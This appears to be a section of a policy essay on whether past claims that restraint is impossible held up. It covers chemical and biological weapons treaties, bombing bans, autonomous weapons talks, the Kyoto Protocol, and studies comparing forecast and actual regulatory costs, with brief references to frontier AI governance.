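5. The team has up to 84 hours inside, under the rules of managed access, and then reports to the council.

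The voting rule in the second step favours the accuser. Tucker calls it a "red light" rule because the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority blocks it. Under a "green light" rule, it would go ahead only if a majority approved, so an accused country with enough allies could keep inspectors out. The fourth step favours the accused country by giving it four and a half days to remove evidence, although large equipment is hard to get past people watching the gate.

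Routine inspection has worked. According to CSIS, by 2004 the OPCW was regularly visiting chemical plants and overseeing the destruction of weapons in Russia, the United States, India, South Korea and Libya. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that treaty members had declared. The chemical industry kept operating and protected its trade secrets well enough that it did not turn against the treaty.

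Challenge inspection has no such record, because no government asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. The American law that put the convention into effect also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, a right the treaty does not give. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, but OPCW investigators later concluded that it was still using chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Inspectors can therefore check what a government has declared and establish afterwards that somebody used gas, but it is much less certain that they could find a hidden stock before anyone used it.

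### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons, separate from any treaty on chemical weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November, and on 10 April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union led a group of countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons, so it goes much further than the Geneva Protocol, but it provides for no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union then and Russia now, can veto an investigation.

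Governments accepted a ban on biological weapons that they could not check, partly because they did not think they were giving up much. Klotz and colleagues recall that many countries saw little military use for the weapons when they negotiated the convention. The United States had already given up its own.

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 and broke it on a very large scale. The FERMENT programme was one part of a much larger effort. In 1979 dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while the United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory. When the convention's members met in March 1980, they only noted the importance of the article on complaints.

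In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme. According to defectors, it had employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 sites. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to inspect one another's facilities, but the visits ended in acrimony in 1994, and ten years later Russia had still not opened a handful of military laboratories to outsiders. Iraq, which had signed the convention in 1972, admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons too. CSIS points out that the convention's own procedures exposed neither country and that its members punished neither.

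Members had tried a mild remedy in 1986, when they promised to send each other yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. By the end of the century only 75 countries had ever sent one, even though a country with nothing to report could file a form saying so.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the members asked a group of experts whether stronger checks were feasible. The group studied 21 possible measures, and in 1994 a special conference concluded that some would help. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would add declarations and inspections to the convention.

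Compliance is harder to check for biological weapons than for chemical ones. According to Tucker, the equipment that grows germs for weapons is essentially the same as the equipment that makes vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yoghurt. Germs also multiply, so a weapons programme needs no large factory or permanent stockpile. Drug companies have good reasons to grow dangerous microbes, so whether the convention forbids the work often depends on its purpose, which an inspector cannot see. Carpenter, who had spent sixteen years on the chemical treaty, roughly rated the difficulty of checking nuclear weapons as 1, chemical weapons as 10 to 100, and biological weapons as 100 to 1,000.

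The draft grew to 253 pages by the autumn of 1997, and a year later it contained 3,200 passages in brackets, marking disagreements. Most countries wanted challenge inspections of some kind. The worst quarrel was over ordinary visits to declared sites, which most European countries wanted to make at random. The United States and Japan objected that random visits would burden industry, threaten its secrets, and probably catch nobody, because a cheat would use an undeclared site.

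The American drug industry had taken much the same position. In 1996 its main trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), endorsed the convention's aims and accepted challenge inspections, provided that three-quarters of a governing council first voted for each one, but it wanted no other visits. Drug companies had more to lose from a leak than makers of bulk chemicals did, because a single engineered microbe could be the product of years of research. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin had been valued at over $1 billion. A false accusation of making biological weapons could also ruin a company's reputation.

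PhRMA therefore objected to the cost of visits and predicted that they would catch little. It did not claim that compliance was impossible to check. By August 2000, members of its committee on the subject had written a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group that wanted a strong protocol. In that paper, Klotz and colleagues agreed on annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed-access provisions copied almost word for word from the chemical treaty. They still disagreed about the other visits, and the industry wanted American law to let plant managers, rather than officials, decide what inspectors saw.

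The drug industry's position fell short of the chemical makers' "unqualified support", and Tucker blames the government for much of the difference. White House staff had largely shut the drug industry out of the talks and did not consult PhRMA when they drew up a new American position in January 1998. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had also been deadlocked with White House staff for the first three years of the talks over how intrusive inspections should be, and the Pentagon continued to regard the convention as essentially unverifiable.

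On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol. According to *Transcript* (Mahley, 2001), the official record of his press conference that day, it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. CSIS reports another American objection, that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack controls on the export of biological equipment. Mahley said officials had looked for a way to fix the text and found none.

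Reporters asked whether drug companies had killed the protocol. Mahley said it was incorrect to attribute the decision to lobbying, and that every government agency had judged whether the protocol met American security aims at an acceptable cost.

He had an obvious interest in saying so, and one of his stated reasons, the risk to business secrets, was the industry's main argument. But some evidence supports his denial. The industry had by then accepted declarations and challenge investigations, which made up much of the draft, but Mahley rejected all of it. The government also had secrets to protect. That September *The New York Times* reported that American defence researchers had built a small germ bomb. Officials said it was purely for research into defences, but a former arms-control official said it would look like a violation to the rest of the world. The drug companies probably made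 it easier for Washington to refuse, but the Pentagon's doubts might well have been enough on their own.

Mahley also stopped short of claiming that checking is impossible. He said that challenge investigations might have some value if they were aimed at genuinely suspicious places, and that the United States objected to how this draft would have handled them. He did not rule out a radically different protocol. In December, however, John Bolton, the State Department official in charge of arms control, called for ending the negotiators' mandate. The chairman suspended the conference for a year, and when it resumed, the members settled for annual discussions that did not cover inspection.

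### A plan to test the claim

Some people in the drug industry thought that the government had given up too early. In 2004 CSIS brought together more than a dozen industry scientists and managers, with over 330 years of experience between them, who openly doubted that the convention was unverifiable. They had no data to prove their case, but they complained that nobody else had data either, even though a 1999 law required the government to hold trial inspections and study the results. Neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had done so.

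The group designed trials for American drug plants, much as the chemical makers had once run their own. Their idea was that a factory hiding a weapons programme has to pretend to be a business, and that people who have spent their careers in the business would notice where the pretence failed. A visit would take about five days:

- The inspectors tour the site, examine its collection of microbes and take a sample of the final product.
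- They read production, purchasing and other records that ought to agree with one another. The company may black out secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.
- They interview staff, both in meetings and at the production line.
- They cross-check whatever looks odd and ask whether the plant makes sense scientifically and financially.

An independent ombudsman and an observer from the host company would each write a separate evaluation. The experts wanted to start with manufacturing plants, where every batch should follow the same process, and then move to development laboratories, where unusual activity is harder to interpret. They counted sixteen similarities between their plan and the US Food and Drug Administration's existing inspections of drug companies. They expected a trial to be more burdensome only in the size of the visiting team and possibly the length of the visit.

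This is only a plan. Its designers chose to inspect openly declared industrial plants, where governments had tended to hide weapons programmes in the past, and it would not help find a small undeclared laboratory. The designers were also volunteers who believed in the project, so their confidence does not show that the industry as a whole would have accepted inspections.

The closest thing to a field test had taken place in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. They never found a filled biological weapon, but they discovered from records that Iraq could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria, and in interviews they found flaws in the cover stories. Iraq confessed in 1995. According to Tucker, critics took the lack of a "smoking gun" as proof that inspectors could not find biological weapons,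 while admirers thought the inspectors had done remarkably well against a government that was hiding evidence. The inspectors' methods resemble those in the 2004 plan, which is a point in the plan's favor. However, the inspectors had years to work and powers that no government would grant voluntarily, so their success shows what is possible only under conditions that an ordinary treaty would not provide.

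The convention still has no inspectors, more than half a century after it was signed. Its members did return to the question of compliance in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of seven subjects. The group met for the ninth time in August 2026. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security group, reports progress on a new body to review scientific developments, but deep divisions among delegations over controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment. The group then had five days of negotiation left, in December, to finish recommendations for a review conference in 2027. *Some progress in clusters* (2026), one of CBW Events' daily reports on the talks, questions whether delegates were moving fast enough to meet that timetable.

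### What the Soviet case implies

The old claim that nobody could control the manufacture of chemical weapons was wrong. Governments agreed on a ban, inspectors have checked compliance at civilian plants since 1997, and the industry has tolerated the inspections. It is still unclear whether the claim was also wrong about hidden stocks.

It is still unknown whether anyone can check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and broke the treaty for some seventeen years before Russia confessed. People often cite it as evidence that checking is impossible, but no inspector had a legal right to visit any of its sites, so it does not show that inspection fails. Nobody tried out the 2001 protocol either. To settle the question, either an attempted check would have to miss a violation, or inspectors under an ordinary treaty would have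 to distinguish plants that comply from plants that don't.

The Soviet case does show that signing a treaty is weak evidence of complying with it. The Soviet Union helped lead the signing in 1972, and its public conduct looked no different from that of countries that complied. The penalty that worked in the two-firm example was missing, because the treaty's members had almost no chance of catching a cheat and punished nobody when the cheating was revealed.

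Without inspections, honest countries cannot prove their innocence. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island from a plane. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to show an airliner his position. Formal consultations ended inconclusively, and no investigator visited the site. An American official telling the truth could offer no better proof than the Soviet officials who had falsely blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

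Signing a ban without inspection can still be reasonable. The United States lost nothing by signing the treaty, because it had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. The same reasoning would be dangerous where cheating could be expected to bring a large advantage, as governments and companies fear in frontier AI, because those who complied would be at a disadvantage if others cheated.

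The convention may also have done some good despite the cheating. It had 188 member countries by 2025. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the fifty years since the convention came into force, and credits it with keeping people safe. It is hard to know how much credit it deserves, because the Geneva Protocol already banned the use of such weapons and many armies had doubted they were worth having. The record also covers only use, not possession, since the Soviet Union kept its programme going through a third of those years.

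## Cases where the claim of impossibility held up

Governments at least agreed to ban germ weapons, but they have found it much harder to limit aerial bombing, weapons that choose their own targets, and greenhouse gases. In each case sceptics said that governments would not agree on a limit or would not keep it, and so far the sceptics have mostly been right.

### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed to ban dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". The delegates had first favoured a permanent ban, but an American, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that nobody had experience of the weapon. Nobody could steer a balloon, he said, so its bombs would fall on people at random, but better aircraft might one day hit their targets and shorten wars. Britain was the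 only major power that refused to sign.

By 1907, when the ban came up for renewal, airships could be steered and aeroplanes could fly. Britain now signed, as did the United States, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. The declaration applied only to wars in which every country fighting had accepted it, so it could not cover a war that involved any of those five. It therefore did not forbid an Italian pilot from dropping grenades on Ottoman forces in Libya in November 1911, or the German airship and aeroplane raids that killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

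Governments accepted the ban while the weapon was nearly useless, and most of the great powers abandoned the ban once the weapon worked. That suggests they were unwilling to give up a useful weapon, not that they were unable to agree on restraint.

The clearest claim of impossibility came from Stanley Baldwin, a senior member of the British government, in November 1932, while a disarmament conference was under way in Geneva. He told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He doubted that any treaty against bombing would survive a war, because a desperate man would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. He added that countries could turn airliners into bombers, so a ban would also require controls on civil aviation.

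Four months later Britain nevertheless proposed to abolish bombing, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", meaning parts of its empire. Germany walked out of the conference that October, and the talks collapsed. When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that same month. In May 1940 they bombed Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet approved raids on German industry. In March 1945 a single American raid on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people.

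Baldwin was right that promises to limit bombing would fail, but wrong that they would fail because desperate countries use whatever weapons they have. Germany bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam while it was winning. In 1945, when it was facing defeat, it had large stocks of nerve gas and did not use them on the battlefield. The European powers had all promised in the Geneva Protocol not to use gas first, and in Europe they kept that promise throughout the war. Both sides feared retaliation in kind, and gas offered little that bombs and shells did not.

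### One word in Geneva

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Each of the convention's protocols covers a kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers.

Sceptics have said throughout that no major military will give up autonomous weapons. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American panel created by Congress, advised against a worldwide ban because it thought that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises and that nobody had the technical means to check. Checking is hard because a drone that needs a human's permission to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and the two may differ only in their software. Armies also have a reason to want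 autonomy in war, since an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In the talks themselves, though, Russian and American diplomats have mostly argued that new limits are unnecessary, rather than impossible, because existing law is enough.

The convention's members met for a review conference in November 2026, the year UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

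*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of his account is hearsay. Russia held up the agenda on the opening day. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in brackets, which marked them as disputed. On the last night, the treaty's supporters kept conceding wording to win over Russia and the United States, offering first a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, and finally an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the reference was gone and "negotiate"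 had been changed to "elaborate".

The members will spend two more years developing an instrument whose legal force is still undecided. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The UN's head of disarmament called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

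The outcome supports the forecast, but it is poor evidence that agreement was impossible. No physical or legal barrier stopped Russia from accepting the word "negotiate". When officials of a country with a veto predict that nobody will agree to a ban, they are partly predicting what their own government will do.

Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one outside the Geneva convention. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for further talks. The landmine ban was made outside the convention too. After the convention produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban, and more than 160 countries eventually joined it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 five members that border Russia announced they were leaving. A treaty on autonomous weapons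 made in the same way might limit many armies, but it would probably not bind the ones sceptics have in mind, which was also the weakness of the 1907 declaration.

### "Not Global, Won't Work"

In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, wealthy countries promised to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States promised a 7% cut. Developing countries, including China and India, promised no cuts.

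American industry began campaigning against the treaty before it was finished. In 1997 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal, car and other companies, advertised against it in *The New York Times*. One advertisement, transcribed by the artist Beatie Wolfe, made two familiar claims, that the treaty carried a "big price tag" and that America's competitors had "everything to gain and nothing to lose". The coalition said that because those competitors would be exempt, American sacrifices would bring no environmental gain. A related campaign used the slogan "Not Global, Won't Work", according to Climate Files' *1997 Newspaper Advertisements by ClimateFacts.org, Global Climate Coalition, trade associations and unions*.

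On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new emissions limits for wealthy countries unless developing countries accepted limits "within the same compliance period", as Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* records. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, giving the same two reasons.

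The second condition was stricter than it looks. Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that even the Montreal Protocol on ozone would not have met it. That treaty, which the Senate had approved unanimously, let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for ten years before they had to cut it, and provided money to help them.

Since 1997, the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half, and China's have more than tripled. The prediction that a treaty without developing countries would not work has therefore come true.

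The prediction of economic ruin has held up less well. An industry-funded study forecast that the Kyoto Protocol would eliminate 2.4 million American jobs and cost each household $2,700 a year. Sunstein calls such figures "wildly inflated", but the United States never joined, so they were never tested there. The European Union did join, and by 2023 its emissions were more than a third below their 1990 level, while its economy had grown by about two-thirds. Some of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries and from factories moving to Asia.

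Forecasts that members would ignore their promises also proved wrong. In 2003, ten of the fifteen countries then in the European Union were well off their targets, and Sunstein thought it highly likely that most would miss them. Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met its first target, helped by the 2008 recession and, for some, by permits bought abroad. Canada, which had ratified the protocol but let its emissions rise sharply, withdrew in 2011.

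### What the two treaties were worth to Washington

Sunstein argues that the two treaties fared differently because American officials expected the United States to gain from one and lose from the other. He compares the estimates available at the time.

| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
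| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result if all parties comply | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if only the United States complies | +1,352 | −325 |

The ozone figures come from the EPA, which projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs. The climate figures are based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

On these numbers, neither treaty was a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two firms. The United States would have gained by limiting CFCs even if no other country had done so, but it would have lost under Kyoto even if every party had complied. Other countries' promises to comply therefore could not have changed its decision on Kyoto.

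The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. The EPA wanted the ozone treaty and gave considerable weight to deaths in the distant future. The same weighting would raise the estimated benefits of limiting greenhouse gases. The estimated cost of Kyoto also ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits. But no reasonable adjustment would close a gap this large, because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

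The effect was tiny because this treaty required small cuts from some countries and none from the rest. A treaty that covered every country might have been well worth having, as Sunstein himself believes. But it would have been much harder to carry out than the ozone treaty, because almost everyone burns fossil fuel, while only a few dozen companies made CFCs. In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) argues that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures are needed to address it.

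### The companies that changed sides

By 2000, BP, Shell, DuPont, Ford and General Motors had all left the Global Climate Coalition, which shut down in 2002. In January 2007 ten large companies, including DuPont, General Electric, BP's American arm and the power company Duke Energy, joined four environmental groups in asking Congress for mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. This was a reversal for the former coalition members. The group wanted cuts of 60–80% by 2050, far deeper than anything in the Kyoto Protocol.

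The alliance changed very little. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill in 2009 that would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate never voted on it. BP and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the alliance in early 2010. DuPont made more than half of American CFCs when it changed its mind about them, but no company accounted for a comparable share of the country's emissions, and many coal, oil and manufacturing firms went on opposing limits.

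American emissions eventually fell, and by the early 2020s they were at about their 1990 level or slightly below it, mainly because gas, wind and solar power had replaced much of the country's coal. The United States therefore got most of the way to its Kyoto target about ten years late, without the treaty and without the predicted collapse. Policy caused part of the decline, but much of it came from switching to gas because it was cheaper, which does not count as restraint.

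### Claims that make themselves true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A claim that restraint is impossible can also be self-fulfilling, but only under certain conditions.

In the earlier example of two firms, with a penalty of 3 for continuing, a firm that holds back earns 10 if its rival also holds back and 3 if its rival continues. A firm that continues earns 9 if its rival holds back and 4 if its rival also continues. If a firm thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, it can expect 7.2 from holding back and 7.0 from continuing, so it holds back. If someone persuades it that the chance is only 40%, it can expect 5.8 from holding back and 6.0 from continuing, so it continues. If both firms believe this lower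 forecast, both continue and conclude that it was correct, but each earns 4 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had held back.

Talk makes a difference only in this middle range of penalties, where each firm does best to copy the other.

By Sunstein's figures, the United States was outside that range on Kyoto because it expected to lose whatever other countries did. China and India may have been inside it. American senators said a treaty was useless without them, and Sunstein thought they were very unlikely to join one without the United States. He acknowledges that nobody knows how other countries would have behaved if the largest emitter had gone first. The industry coalition, which told the public that the treaty would fail, also had a more direct way to bring that about, because it paid for advertisements to turn the public against the treaty.

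Baldwin's speech probably had less effect. His own government proposed a ban a few months later, and Germany would have rearmed anyway. But the belief he expressed to Parliament, that the only defence was attack, shaped what Britain built. A country that believes this builds bombers, which gives its neighbours a reason to build them too.

Autonomous weapons look like the best candidate for a case where restraint really is impossible. American advisers say that Russian promises could not be trusted, and Russia's refusal even to negotiate makes that seem right. Each army's programme then gives the other a reason to continue its own. Neither has offered to stop, so it is unknown whether either would if it trusted the other.

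### "Not yet"

Advocates of restraint can argue that all three verdicts are provisional. A list drawn up in 1969 would have included American ratification of the Geneva Protocol, which the Senate approved in 1974, and one from early 1986 would have included a CFC phase-out. Even bombing is now subject to some limits. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which more than 170 countries have accepted, bans treating a whole city as a single target. The United States has not ratified it, and armies have violated it, but no treaty contained such a rule in 1945.

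This is a good reply, and it means we cannot say "never". But it could be made about any failure at any date, so it needs a test that it could fail, such as whether the refusal continues after the reason given for it is gone. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country, including China and India, sets a target for its own emissions. This removed the main complaint about Kyoto, which was its exemption for developing countries. The United States joined, left, rejoined, and left again in January 2026, so the exemption was evidently not the only obstacle.

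Restraint can also come too late to protect what it was meant to protect. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1997 will stay in the air for centuries, so an agreement in 2040 to cut emissions would not be equivalent to the one that the industry coalition called unworkable in 1997. The 1977 rule came too late for Tokyo. There may still be time to limit autonomous weapons. Activists told ABC News that drones able to choose their own targets have struck in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. The members of the Geneva convention have given themselves until 2028. The sceptics will have been wrong if the members produce binding limits that Russia and the United States accept, but they will have much better evidence than they have now if those two countries then break the limits in a war.

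## How often the claim has been wrong

The sceptics were right about bombing and wrong about PVC, but nobody seems to have counted how often such sceptics are right. Economists have come closest, by comparing the forecast costs of rules already in force with the costs they found afterwards.

### Forecast and actual costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, examined 25 rules on pollution and workplace safety, most of them American. They used only regulators' cost forecasts, because companies have a motive to exaggerate. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure came within 25% of it, or within its stated margin of error. For total cost, they found 12 forecasts too high, 5 accurate and 2 too low, and could not judge the other 6. For the cost of each unit of pollution removed, they found 12 too high, 7 accurate and 6 too low.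 On that measure, the EPA and OSHA together overestimated six times and underestimated six times.

The published version of Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) covered 28 rules. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011), an EPA economist's survey of ten such reviews, lists that study's cost estimates as 15 too high, 11 accurate and 3 too low. Those add up to 29, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

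The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) had already reviewed eight of the 80 or so major workplace standards that OSHA had issued since 1970. According to Simpson, every OSHA cost forecast that included a number was too high. OSHA had a reason to estimate high. It has to persuade the courts that an industry can comply, so it bases its figures on conventional equipment and leaves out unproven methods.

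The EPA has checked few of its forecasts. *Assessing Impacts of EPA's Regulations Through Retrospective Studies* (1999), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that researchers had re-examined only 5 of the 101 economically significant rules the agency issued from 1981 through 1998. EPA (2014) then published four case studies of five rules: two for paper mills, and one each for arsenic in drinking water, locomotive exhaust and the pesticide methyl bromide. Its economists had trouble finding cost data.

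Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, included those five among 13 EPA rules. They concluded that the agency's cost forecasts had probably been too high for both paper-mill rules and for methyl bromide, at least for some of those affected, and too low for some locomotives. They could not tell for arsenic. They could judge the total cost of only three of the 13 rules, and they declined to say whether EPA forecasts generally run high or low. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reported eight comparisons for federal rules. The forecast was too high in six and too low in two, and five of the six overestimates came from a single study of household appliances.

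The table adds three more reviews that Simpson summarises: one by the economist Hart Hodges (1997), one by the White House budget office (2005) and one for the British government (2006).

| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | OSHA | 8 | All with figures | 0 | 0 |
| Hodges | Industry, at least in part | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
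| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | Regulators | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| White House budget office | Regulators | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British government review | Regulators | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | US agencies | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues | EPA | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up the rows would count some rules more than once, since nine of the budget office's cases come from Harrington and colleagues.

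Industry forecasts look worse than regulators'. In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the forecast was more than double the outcome. Harrington and colleagues object that only some of his forecasts came from industry, and that some of his outcomes were really later forecasts. But in 1980 the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared the two groups directly. They found that industry had overestimated capital spending for four of five rules and the EPA for three, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

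Forecasts of what rules will cost can look too high on average even when the forecasters are unbiased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so an honest forecaster says 100. The forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. The average ratio is 1⅓, which looks like exaggeration even though the forecaster made no mistake. Simpson, who gives this example, adds that a few very expensive surprises can balance many rules that turn out cheap. He tested 18 rules with usable figures and could not rule out that regulators were right on average, though individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to eleven times that figure.

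### Why a high forecast is not a claim of impossibility

These studies do not measure how often a claim of impossibility was wrong. Most of the forecasts came from the regulators who issued the rules. They would not have to comply themselves, and they had already decided that industry could.

Industry forecasts usually give only a dollar amount. Pew's *Industry Opposition to Government Regulation*, a campaign fact sheet from 2010, reprints ten of Hodges's comparisons. It lists the cotton dust rule as costing $700 million a year in the forecast and $205 million in practice. The forecast was more than three times the actual cost, but a forecast of $700 million is not a claim that the mills could not pay it.

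A low final cost can support a claim of impossibility. Under OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, companies spent far less than the agency had expected, mainly because many did not fully comply. Plants that handled lead met another OSHA rule largely by giving workers protective gear, and the air inside stayed heavily contaminated for years. In a table of costs, the estimates for both rules count as too high, but anyone who had said that lead plants could not clean their air could cite the lead rule as evidence.

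Delay can also make a reasonable warning look wrong, as the carmakers' case suggests. Harrington and colleagues think that postponed rules would often have cost closer to the original forecast if they had taken effect at once. But people sometimes adapt very quickly. In the 1970s, American officials forecast that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle would require destroying at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices once the limit was official, and only three cows were destroyed.

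Regulators can also be too optimistic. The EPA's 2010 renewable fuel rule depended on large amounts of cheap ethanol made from grasses and farm waste. The technology did not reach commercial scale, as Fraas and colleagues recount, and the agency had to lower its quotas. The rule required companies to make something rather than to hold back, but it shows that a government can require what an industry cannot do.

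### Collections of false alarms

Some campaigners have collected these warnings. The Cry Wolf Project's *Environmental Protection* page pairs remarks by opponents of environmental laws with evidence against them. It gives no rule for choosing the remarks, and a warning that came true would not belong there. All four remarks are about money, and none of the speakers says a law could not work. The page also covers climate bills that Congress never passed, so nobody could test the warnings about those.

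*Cry Wolf* (2015), by the Swedish environmental group ChemSec, takes the same approach. ChemSec set out to describe industry's exaggerations, so a rule that cost as much as industry had warned would not be included. The group published the first edition in 2004, during the European Union's debate over a new chemicals law. Many of the examples came from an earlier report on what industry had said in negotiations.

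Some of ChemSec's comparisons are also loose. It reports that European carmakers predicted catalytic converters would cost £400–600 a car, and that manufacturers later sold them to retailers for £30–50 each. The second figure is the price of one part, and ChemSec concedes that there were other costs it could not find.

The collection contains a reversal by the main British oil suppliers. When the EU planned to cut the sulphur in diesel, they said it would be prohibitively expensive or even impossible to supply more than 10% of Britain's demand with the cleaner fuel. They also warned that both refineries at Milford Haven in Wales would have to close. In 1999 all the major producers in Britain announced they would sell only low-sulphur diesel, and the refineries stayed open.

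Claims can also grow stronger as campaigners repeat them. Of the ten entries in Pew's table, only the one on halons is about possibility rather than cost. It reads "phase out not possible" for 1989. ChemSec more accurately describes a disagreement that year among members of the UN's halon committee.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* lists technologies, including weapons, that governments or scientists could apparently have built but did not. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists others, such as human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering. Both lists cover technologies that people held back from even though they looked valuable. Because they leave out technologies that somebody tried and failed to stop, they show that restraint happens but not how often. They also do not record whether anyone had called restraint impossible. It is hard to know how valuable an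 unbuilt technology would have been, and Grace acknowledges that some of the weapons may not have been useful.

### Twelve out of how many?

A list of 12 reversals would not show how often industries reverse their claims of impossibility, because the rate also depends on how many such claims they made. Twelve reversals would be 80% of 15 claims but 10% of 120.

A sample can overstate how often industries reverse themselves even if it includes some cases without a reversal. Suppose industries made 120 claims and reversed themselves on 12, or 10%, and historians wrote about all 12 reversals but only 3 of the other 108 claims. A careful reader would find those 15 cases and conclude that industries reverse themselves 80% of the time.

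The size of the error depends on how much more likely a reversal is to be recorded than any other claim. In the example, historians recorded every reversal but only one in 36 of the other claims, so a reversal was 36 times as likely to be recorded. The recorded odds of a reversal are 12 to 3, or 4 to 1. Dividing by 36 gives true odds of 1 to 9, which means 10% of all the claims ended in a reversal.

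| How many times likelier a reversal is to be recorded | True share of reversals, if the recorded share is 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 36 | 10% |

Companies that call a rule impossible and then comply with it are probably written about much more often than companies that make the same claim and never face the rule, because a reversal makes a better story, though nobody knows how much more often.

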